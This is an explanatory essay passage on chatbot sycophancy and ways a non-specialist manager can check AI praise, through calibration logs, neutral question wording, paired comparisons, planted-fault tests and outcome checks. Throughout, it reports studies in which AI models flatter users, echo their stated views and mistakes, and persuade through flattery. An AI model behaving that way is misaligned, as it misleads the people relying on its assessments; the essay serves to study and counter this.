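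Puppart and Aru's study is a weak test of AI education in general because it involved only 36 students and about four minutes of reading. They cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task.

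Lessons may work better when they teach people which questions not to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask ChatGPT high-risk questions without changing their willingness to ask low-risk ones. The manager needs this kind of selective caution, but the trial measured what people intended to do rather than what they did.

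Bad advice can still mislead people after longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions some of them received, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who received error-free suggestions. Because every physician had taken the programme, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

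### Training people to resist sycophancy

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training aimed at sycophancy itself. The 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by importance in imaginary survival situations. They made a first ranking alone, discussed it with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one. They did this for two situations before the training and two after.

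Participants whose first rankings were closer to those of experts received better advice from the chatbot, and those who included more wrong items received advice with more wrong items in it. The more of a participant's errors the chatbot repeated, the worse the final ranking tended to be. The people who most need correction therefore seem to get the least, which is a problem for non-specialists.

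All 60 participants watched a video that explained AI and warned about sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned general ways to write clearer prompts. The other 32 learned to notice when the chatbot was simply agreeing with them, to keep their own assumptions out of their prompts, and to ask for criticism and evidence.

After the sycophancy training, the odds that the chatbot put a participant's wrong item at the same rank fell by about three-quarters, compared with the change in the control group. But the proportion of wrong items that it repeated anywhere in its ranking did not fall detectably. For example, if a participant wrongly ranked a compass second, the chatbot was less likely than before to rank it second too, but about as likely to include it somewhere in its ranking. Participants' final rankings did not improve detectably either.

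Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Before the training, the chatbot had followed the order of wrong items more closely for the sycophancy group than for the control group, and some of that difference might have disappeared without the training. But the control group had also heard about sycophancy, so the comparison measures only what the extra training added and leaves out any benefit of the basic warning.

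### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

The best-known example of a lesson that may have backfired is a 2023 experiment with 758 junior consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half of them worked on a business case in which they had to choose the brand with the most potential for growth. The case had a right answer, but to find it they had to read interview notes carefully as well as a spreadsheet. The experiment's designers made sure that GPT-4 would get the answer wrong on a first attempt.

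In one experiment, some consultants worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. According to *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), the training taught good ways to use GPT-4 and let people practise. It also showed them an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and warned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the academic paper on the experiment, reports the results.

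| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence of the argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The training clearly failed to protect people, since those who received it did much worse than those without AI. It is less certain that the training made them do worse than untrained GPT-4 users. Candelon and colleagues write that the trained group did considerably worse, but the academic paper reports p-values between 0.08 and 0.10 for that difference, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The figures are compatible with any effect from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of about 22.

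Candelon and colleagues wondered whether training had made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The trained group spent significantly less time on the case than the untrained GPT-4 users, which is consistent with overconfidence but does not prove it. Fernandes and colleagues also found that people with more technical knowledge of AI judged their own performance less accurately. The same kind of training slightly improved scores on product-design tasks that suited GPT-4, from 5.68 to 5.86 out of 10. People may therefore have learned to use GPT-4 more effectively without learning when not to use it.

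GPT-4 users also wrote more coherent arguments even when they chose the wrong brand. Their managers would have found those mistakes harder to spot.

### Scoring predictions against outcomes

People can learn from warnings and lessons that they may be too confident, but not by how much. They can find out by writing down a probability before each outcome is known and later comparing the probabilities with what happened.

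That takes many predictions, because a single result shows very little. If a plan the manager called 90% certain fails, she may have been overconfident, or it may have been the one plan in ten that she expected to fail. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites studies in which, perhaps for this reason, neither learning the outcome of each judgement nor receiving a score such as the Brier score improved people's calibration. Shaw and Nave's payments and immediate feedback did help people reject wrong AI answers, but that is a different skill from judging how certain to be.

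Successful calibration training has usually combined instruction with feedback on each person's pattern of errors. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published an early study of such training in 1980. Training also reduced overconfidence in the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events over several years. However, such training often needs 100 or more judgements to estimate how far one person's confidence is off.

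### A log of 20 projects

Suppose the manager keeps a log of 20 projects that a chatbot has praised. For each one she writes down what will count as success, such as every customer record being in the new database by 1 June. She also records how likely she thinks success is after reading the praise. When the projects are finished, she groups them by confidence. (The numbers are invented.)

| Confidence | Projects | Expected successes | Actual successes | Success rate |
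|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 50% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| All | 20 | 15.2 | 10 | 50% |

Her average confidence was 76%, but only half the projects succeeded. Her Brier score was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time. If she had given each group its actual success rate, it would have been 0.23. So the next time she feels 90% sure of a project the chatbot has praised, she should plan as if the chance were nearer 60%.

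She can learn more by also writing down her confidence before she asks the chatbot. Suppose she had given all 20 projects a 60% chance then. Her score would have been 0.26, which would mean her forecasts got worse after she read the praise. Without the earlier figures, she could not tell whether the chatbot had made her overconfident or she had been overconfident all along.

Twenty projects are enough to reveal a large error but not to measure it precisely. If her 90% forecasts had been well calibrated, she would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing six or fewer successes in ten, so she can be fairly sure that she is overconfident in that group. But a well-calibrated person would see eight or fewer successes about 26% of the time, so a milder problem could easily go unnoticed in a log this short. The log also doesn't show that she can tell her better projects from her worse ones, because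 with so few cases, a gap as large as the one between her 90% and 50% groups could easily be luck.

She also can't tell from the log whether the chatbot's praise predicts success, because the log contains only projects that the chatbot praised. She should therefore log the projects it criticised too. Any she drops will have no outcome to record, so she would have to go ahead with some of them or find out how similar projects turned out elsewhere.

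### How well managers forecast

A large study of American companies suggests that such a log would show many managers that their forecasts are inaccurate and too optimistic. Bloom and colleagues paid firms more than $1.1 million in total to forecast their own results, including next-quarter revenue. Only 18% of the forecasts were within 10% of the outcome, and on average they were 16% too optimistic. Economists who predicted the study's findings beforehand expected about half as much inaccuracy and bias.

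Many of the errors were predictable, because firms that had been wrong in one direction tended to be wrong in the same direction again. Among firms that had answered at least eight times, lasting differences between firms explained more than 30% of the errors. A company that keeps its old forecasts could therefore correct some of its future ones. It would have to use its own record, because firms differed too much for a standard 16% reduction to suit them all.

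Bloom and colleagues also ran four randomised trials of ways to improve the forecasts. Neither training nor asking managers to think through different possibilities had a measurable effect. Helping firms use their data better and paying them more for accuracy improved forecasts modestly while the help or extra pay lasted, but none of the four methods improved forecasts in later rounds of the survey. A company that wants better forecasts may therefore have to keep scoring them rather than hold a single workshop.

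Managers have some idea which of their forecasts are doubtful. In a study of American manufacturing plants, Bloom and Davis found that forecasts were less accurate when managers said they were less certain, but the ranges the managers gave were still much too narrow. The managers had some discrimination but poor calibration, and poor calibration is the problem a log is best suited to fix.

Companies may also reward overconfidence. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Forecasting fails* describes research on plant managers who compete for money from headquarters. Managers who sound certain win more resources, even if they turn out to be wrong, because admitting doubt looks weak. In such a company, the manager might keep an honest log in private and still tell her boss that she is 90% sure. Scoring would help more if headquarters looked at managers' scores before deciding whose plants to fund.

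### Practice with AI advice

The manager also has to learn how far to trust the chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people five reasoning questions to discuss with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

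After four conversations, each followed by the correct answer, an AI that had always been right persuaded participants 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and participants showed no sign of having learned which AI to trust. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so an AI that praises its users may be able to keep their trust without being reliable.

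The researchers could reveal the answers to the reasoning questions immediately, and the AI was consistently good or bad in two of the three groups. The manager may wait months to learn whether a plan worked, and her chatbot will probably be right about some things and wrong about others. She would need many more cases to learn which kinds of things it gets right.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* tested whether an AI can teach people to be less sure of themselves. Three hundred novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new pictures with neither feedback nor AI.

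The AI was right about 94% of the time. The researchers presented its predictions differently to three groups. The first saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy justified. The second saw corrected probabilities, which were usually close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Since half the cells were blasts, a person's Brier score is approximately

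0.25 + calibration error − discrimination.

In the cautious group, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 and discrimination rose from 0.058 to about 0.068. These changes improved the average Brier score from about 0.26 to 0.22, and calibration accounted for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. The gain in discrimination was not reliably larger than in the other groups. People seem to have learned to be less sure in general, rather than to recognise which cells were hard to classify.

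The other two groups received as much feedback, but their calibration did not improve. This supports the view that learning one outcome at a time is not enough. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's confidence moves towards the confidence of the AI they work with. The novices in this experiment started out overconfident, so a cautious AI improved their calibration by lowering their confidence. A chatbot that calls every plan excellent would raise the manager's confidence and make their calibration worse.

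An AI that understates its confidence could lead people to rely on it too little if they used its advice for real decisions. The researchers recommend keeping its accurate probabilities available and telling learners when the display has been adjusted for teaching. They tested people in one session on one task, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other topics.

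*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which people tried other ways to correct their self-confidence, either imagining how they might be wrong or treating their judgements as bets. These exercises helped them rely on AI more appropriately in tasks with a fixed set of answers, but were not enough on their own.

### Slow outcomes and different subjects

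A manager who finishes 20 projects a year would need five years to log 100 of them. By then she would probably have changed chatbots several times, and a record of how often one model's praise was justified may be of little use for judging the next model's praise. Her record of her own overconfidence should stay useful longer, although her overconfidence could also change if a new model flattered her more or less than the old one.

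She can get results sooner by predicting smaller steps. Before a trial run of the migration, for example, she could write down how likely it is to finish within six hours and how likely it is to lose no records. If each project had five such steps, she could have 100 scored predictions within a year. They would contain less information than predictions about 100 separate projects, because one hidden fault could make several steps of the same project fail.

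Good scores on these steps may not carry over to other decisions. Someone who has learned how long it takes to copy a database may still be far too sure that customers will like a new product. The chatbot also overpraises more in some subjects than in others, so the manager should keep separate records for technical and commercial predictions, even though each will take longer to fill. For plans that take years to show results, she may never have enough outcomes to score.

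## Asking an AI for an assessment that can be trusted

The manager may wait years for enough scored predictions, but she can immediately change how she asks for an assessment. Suppose she writes: "This is my plan to move all our customer records in one weekend. I'm convinced it will work, but I'm nervous." That message shows that she wrote the plan, likes it and would welcome reassurance, none of which affects whether the plan will work.

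### Cues to leave out

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured the first two cues by repeating a test from Sharma and colleagues on GPT-5.4-mini. An AI judge decided whether feedback on the same work was more positive with or without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, a remark with no effect would score about 50%. The feedback was more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when the user added "I wrote" and in 94.7% with "I really like". "I did not write" scored 45.6%, so the manager gains little by disowning the plan and can leave out who wrote it. These percentages measure how often the feedback was more positive, but not by how much.

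*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models softened or withheld criticism of the same content when it was presented as the user's own. Adding information about the user's emotional state raised Gemini's sycophancy by another 17 to 25 percentage points on Reddit posts about personal conflicts.

She can also ask a question instead of stating her opinion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, with ten statements about the same claim for each question. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version, and AI judges scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions scored near zero, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Statements with "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy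 than those with "I believe", which drew more than plain statements.

The researchers then tried to repair the statements. The table gives their estimates on a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic.

| What happened to the statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model received an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
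| A separate model rewrote it as a question first | −0.55 |

Writing in the third person helped much less. In a separate comparison, changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the estimate from 1.42 to 1.19, while the instruction not to be sycophantic lowered it to 0.73.

Questions do better partly because of how agreement is measured, since a question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The study shows that questions reduce agreement, but its topics had no right answers, so it doesn't show that questions make answers more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, *Ask Don't Tell*, adds that the tests used single messages written for the experiment, and that real conversations are messier.

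A question can still reveal what the user wants to hear. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement in 105 of the models, and by 24 points on average across all 106. Users can't avoid this problem by sounding unsure. Ending with "right?" lowered agreement in many newer models, but ending with "maybe?" drew 27.3 points more agreement than "right?". Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 points less often than it did for a plain question when the user wrote "right?", and 14 points more often when the user wrote "maybe?".

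Even among plain questions, the wording affected how often models said yes. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time and to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, or 31% when the second question also named the alternative. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so a model could say yes to both, which doesn't help anyone choose. If the manager asks whether she should go ahead with her plan, the model may say yes because the plan is acceptable, even though a better one exists. She could instead describe the weekend plan and a three-week alternative, and ask which is less likely to lose records and where each could fail.

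### Starting without memory

A new chat does not remove every cue if the chatbot keeps a profile of its user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile drawn from the conversations raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It had no significant effect on GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

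The rise that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with a user profile averaged 7 points but varied widely between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, and a long technical conversation slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The personal content seems to cause the rise, rather than the length of the history.

Switching off memory is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't remove most of the sycophancy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) classed only 5.5% of the sycophancy it found as specific to a few user profiles. Another 57.8% came from questions that triggered sycophancy for at least three-quarters of the profiles. Openly inviting the AI to disagree may help more. When given no user profile, the models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with 34.2%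 of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. But the messages made different claims, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

### An instruction to be objective

Many chatbots accept standing instructions, and Naveed and Fain tested how much such instructions can change a model's responses. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three system prompts or left it at its default. The objective prompt instructed it to judge claims on their merits, point out flawed assumptions without being asked, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence, while being respectful and not combative. The mildly sycophantic prompt prioritized agreement but allowed gentle criticism, and the strongly sycophantic one instructed the model never to contradict the user.

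| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on neutral exam questions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Correct after a user argued for a wrong answer | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Excused both sides of the same personal conflict | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |

The prompts hardly changed what the model could answer when nobody pressed it, but under pressure the objective version kept far more of its correct answers. Its feedback was still more positive in 65.2% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, so the manager should avoid saying she likes the work even if she uses such a prompt.

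Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned people to the four versions. In the first study, 200 participants discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. The default already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time on three sets of opinion questions.

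The four groups changed their opinions about equally often. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default, but the overall difference between versions was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). The policy questions had no right answers, so there is no way to tell whether the people who became less sure were better calibrated.

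In the second study, 198 participants wrote two emails, one of them a complaint about a wrong delivery, and revised them after feedback from the AI. An AI grader that was not told which version had given the feedback scored the emails from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the default, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. Final quality did not differ detectably between versions. The confidence interval for the difference between the objective version and the default ran from −0.13 to +0.18 points, so objective feedback probably made little difference on this task.

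That result is weaker evidence about the manager's plan, because most adults can write a complaint and judge whether a suggestion improves it, whereas she depends on the chatbot to notice a missing backup. The study also can't separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of the objective version's brisk tone. Still, she should expect to enjoy a more accurate adviser less, and she shouldn't switch back for that reason.

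### Comparing instead of scoring

Even a chatbot that calls every plan excellent can be asked which of two plans is better. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models judge better when they compare two options. It pairs 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers with copies that each contain one serious flaw, typically made by changing about 2% of the text. The set excludes pairs that a panel of models found easy.

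On a sample of 1,000 pairs, every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate at identifying the sound proposal when it scored each one alone from 0 to 100 than when it saw both together. Claude Opus 5, the best at scoring proposals alone, gave the sound one the higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Comparison has its own bias, because the order of the proposals affects the AI's choice. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound proposal in about 66% of single comparisons, but it picked it in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It was therefore right in only one order for 46% of pairs and wrong in both for 11%. Someone who asked in both orders and ignored verdicts that changed would have had an answer for 54% of pairs, and about 80% of those answers would have been right (43 / 54). The manager can do the same by using a new chat for each order.

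The pairs in this experiment were almost identical, while two real plans differ in many ways. Models also chose flawed proposals for being more specific, more open about their methods or closer to common practice, so a detailed bad plan may rank above a brief good one. And a ranking doesn't show whether the better plan is good enough. The manager can partly solve this by including in the ranking an old plan whose results she knows.

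### Demands for harsh criticism

Some users try to avoid flattery by telling the chatbot to be brutal. Suppose it then reports serious flaws in all 20 of 20 unsound plans and in 19 of 20 sound ones (invented numbers). The likelihood ratio of its criticism is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. If 80% of plans are unsound, a harsh review raises the probability that a particular plan is unsound to only 81%. The instruction has made the answers harsher without making them better at distinguishing good plans from bad ones, and a manager who takes the review seriously may drop a sound plan.

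*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found something similar with a milder instruction. Telling models not to be sycophantic made Llama agree more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with the user than without the instruction.

Asking an AI to look for particular errors works better than asking it to take a particular tone. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an early study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to "review the paper" but did better when asked to detect errors. Ebadian and colleagues found that models improved on difficult pairs of proposals when told that one contained a flaw, and improved further when told what kind of flaw it was. Every pair did contain a flaw, however, so the same prompt might produce imaginary flaws in a sound plan. The manager should therefore ask where each fault is, what would go wrong because of it and how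 she could check, since a vague objection gives her nothing specific to ask a database engineer about.

### A test with planted faults

None of these methods shows the manager how much to trust her own chatbot's praise. She can measure that by submitting work whose quality she already knows. The startup founder on Reddit submitted only deliberately bad ideas, but the test also needs good ones.

She could collect ten plans that worked and ask an engineer to plant one serious fault in a copy of each, such as deleting the backup step. If she chose the faults herself, she would plant only those she could recognise, so the engineer has to choose them. She then decides what will count as praise and submits all 20 plans in random order, each in a separate chat with the same neutral wording. Suppose these are the results.

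| | Praised | Not praised |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 10 | 0 |
| Faulty plans | 8 | 2 |

The chatbot praised 100% of the sound plans and 80% of the faulty ones, so a sound plan is 1.25 times as likely to be praised as a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.8). If 20% of new plans are sound, praise raises the chance that a plan is sound from 20% to about 24%, which is too little to justify going ahead.

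Ten plans of each kind give only a rough answer. The true rate of praise for faulty plans could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If the chatbot praises all good plans, the ratio would then be between about 2.3 and 1.0. The two unpraised plans also don't prove that missing praise is a reliable warning, because a chatbot that withheld praise from one good plan in five would still praise all ten good plans about 11% of the time.

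She should also count how often the chatbot names the planted fault, because it may withhold praise for a trivial reason and still miss the deleted backup. The planted faults need to resemble real ones in type and severity, and she has to repeat the test when the model changes.

### How many planted faults AI reviewers find

Litvak (2026) ran the same kind of test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and giving the papers to 11 AI systems. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and a commercial reviewing tool found the fewest, 30. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had removed something the paper needed. For example, no system flagged the removal of one paper's statement that it reported all its measures. A missing backup step is also an omission, so a review that finds no problems is weak evidence that the step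 is there.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 systems on them. They also submitted clean copies to measure false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. Most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. AI models judged most of the results, with some mechanical checks.

Detailed instructions helped some models far more than others. On the astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of errors when asked in one sentence for a referee's report and 37.3% when given 978 lines of instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, and GPT-5.5 only from 60.5% to 61.3%. With the same prompt, these three models differed by up to about 50 points, so the manager may gain more by choosing a better model than by writing more detailed instructions.

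### Second opinions from other models

Different models miss different errors, so it's a good idea to ask more than one. Litvak's best system found 71 errors, and all 11 together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

But the 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 a paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. A psychologist could sort through them, but a non-specialist who collects every objection to her plan would have hundreds to assess and lack the expertise to assess them.

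Models also share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In Ebadian and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked the sound proposal in both orders on about 69% of pairs on average. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on at most about 53 of the 1,858 pairs, but they all failed on 290. Human reviewers accepted only two-thirds of a sample of such pairs as valid, which would still leave about 190. Models from three companies can therefore agree on a bad plan much more often than three equally accurate independent experts would.

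A model is particularly unreliable at assessing work it helped to write, because models tend to rate their own output above other work. If the chatbot has rewritten the manager's plan, she should not ask it to compare the new version with an engineer's plan.

A second opinion helped Allan Brooks, who had come to believe he had made a mathematical discovery. He formed this belief during a conversation with ChatGPT that Jain and colleagues put at 300 hours, and he kept it even after he suspected flattery. In 2025 he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which answered that it was almost certainly not real.

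Gemini had not taken part in the long conversation, and disagreement from a chatbot that tends to agree is better evidence than praise. However, Brooks already had doubts by then, and if his question revealed them, Gemini may have been agreeing with him rather than judging the mathematics. Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study guard against this by posing as somebody else. The manager could give a second chatbot only the plan, without the first chatbot's verdict, and ask about it in two separate chats, once as a supporter and once as a sceptic. If its verdict changes to match her role, she can ignore it.

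## Checks that do not depend on the AI's opinion

A second chatbot can only give the manager another opinion. If she runs the migration on a copy of the database and counts the records afterwards, the count won't depend on any chatbot's opinion of her plan. She can do this even though she couldn't have written the plan herself, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it.

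### When checking is easier than producing

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, it can take an impractically long time to colour a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

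Fok and Weld compared 29 results from experiments in which an AI gave people advice and explained it. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and each time people working with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation mostly showed what had influenced the AI, such as which words led it to flag a review as possibly fake. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not outperform whichever was better alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without the explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

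In the first study of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Seeing the route made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones.

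The researchers explain this as a choice about effort. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the drawn route saves little work. In a large maze, following the route is far quicker than searching for one. Their later studies fit this account, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a right answer paid more.

A check can show that an argument is bad without showing that its conclusion is wrong, so the manager's plan may still be good even if an argument for it fails. Checking that nothing is missing from the plan can also be as hard as writing it. The manager can confirm that it includes a backup by finding that step, but to confirm that it includes every necessary step, she would have to know what they all are.

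### Sources and explanations

Many chatbots now link to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested whether these links helped 308 people answer difficult factual questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water.

| What came with the AI's answer | Accepted a correct answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
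| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. The 2025 experiment in *From Text to Trust* is consistent with this, as adding AI-written analysis to an AI's predictions of income and reoffending did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance.

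Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Those who clicked may already have been more careful, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

Some wrong answers contained a contradiction that anyone could have noticed. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The manager can look for such contradictions in any plan that contains numbers, even if she knows nothing about databases.

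People read more when the evidence is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 non-experts an AI's verdicts on claims such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as was used to build it. Participants could open two supporting documents in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim. They were about twice as likely to use a correct verdict (73.4%) as a wrong one (35.7%).

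This experiment had no group without documents, so it does not show how much the documents helped. Participants could also ask for more research instead of using a verdict, without penalty. The researchers had told them to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, and a chatbot's links come with no such assurance. The manager could ask the chatbot which page of the database maker's documentation supports each command, then open the page herself. She would learn what the command does, but not whether her plan needs it.

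### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

Some researchers make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that interrupt automatic acceptance of advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such methods with 199 people. The methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the methods also made people use less of the correct advice.

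Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found few significant differences in overreliance between the designs it tested for AI-assisted writing.

Answering first did not clearly help physicians either. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working through a case themselves. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's response, while those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on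 the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored higher than the physicians did without it, so its advice was more likely to help them than to mislead them.

The physicians who answered first also pasted their answers into the chat, and this seems to have influenced the AI, even though it was instructed to begin with an independent analysis. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any diagnoses. The manager should therefore write down her own view but keep it out of the chat. Her view of a database plan may not be worth much, but she will at least be able to see how much the chatbot changed it.

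### Tests against outcomes

A trial migration is a test against an outcome. If a chatbot has written code for her, she can run it on cases that the chatbot has not seen and for which she knows the right answer. Her sales background helps because she knows which customers have two addresses or share a name. If the chatbot also writes the tests, the tests and the code may contain the same misunderstanding.

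She needs to check enough records to catch rare faults. If the code damages one record in 100, a check of 100 randomly chosen records has a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 records, the chance falls to 5%. But if the code damages only one record in 1,000, a check of 300 has a 74% chance of missing the fault. For faults that rare, she needs a check that covers every record, such as comparing each customer's total purchases before and after the move.

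A founder can test a business idea by asking people to pay for it. A purchase is better evidence than praise from a chatbot or a friend because the buyer gives up money. As an invented example, suppose that a viable product would sell to 20% of the people the founder approaches, and a hopeless one to 2%. The founder approaches 20 strangers and decides beforehand that at least two sales will count as success. A viable product would pass this test 93% of the time and a hopeless one 6% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 16. If the product had a 22% chance of being viable, a pass would raise that to 81% and a failure would lower it to 2%. In the earlier example, a chatbot's praise raised the chance that a plan was sound from 20% to only 22%.

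Someone with a theory needs a prediction that could fail, preferably one that rival theories do not share. Suppose a manager and her chatbot agree that customers are leaving because of poor service rather than high prices. She could offer a discount to a randomly chosen half of her customers. If price is the reason, fewer customers should leave from that half than from the other. If poor service is the reason, the discount should make little difference. She has to write down her prediction before the test, because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation for either result.

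Some decisions can't practically be tested first. A company can't merge with a rival for a month as a trial. A strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and a single good result may be luck.

### Proof checkers

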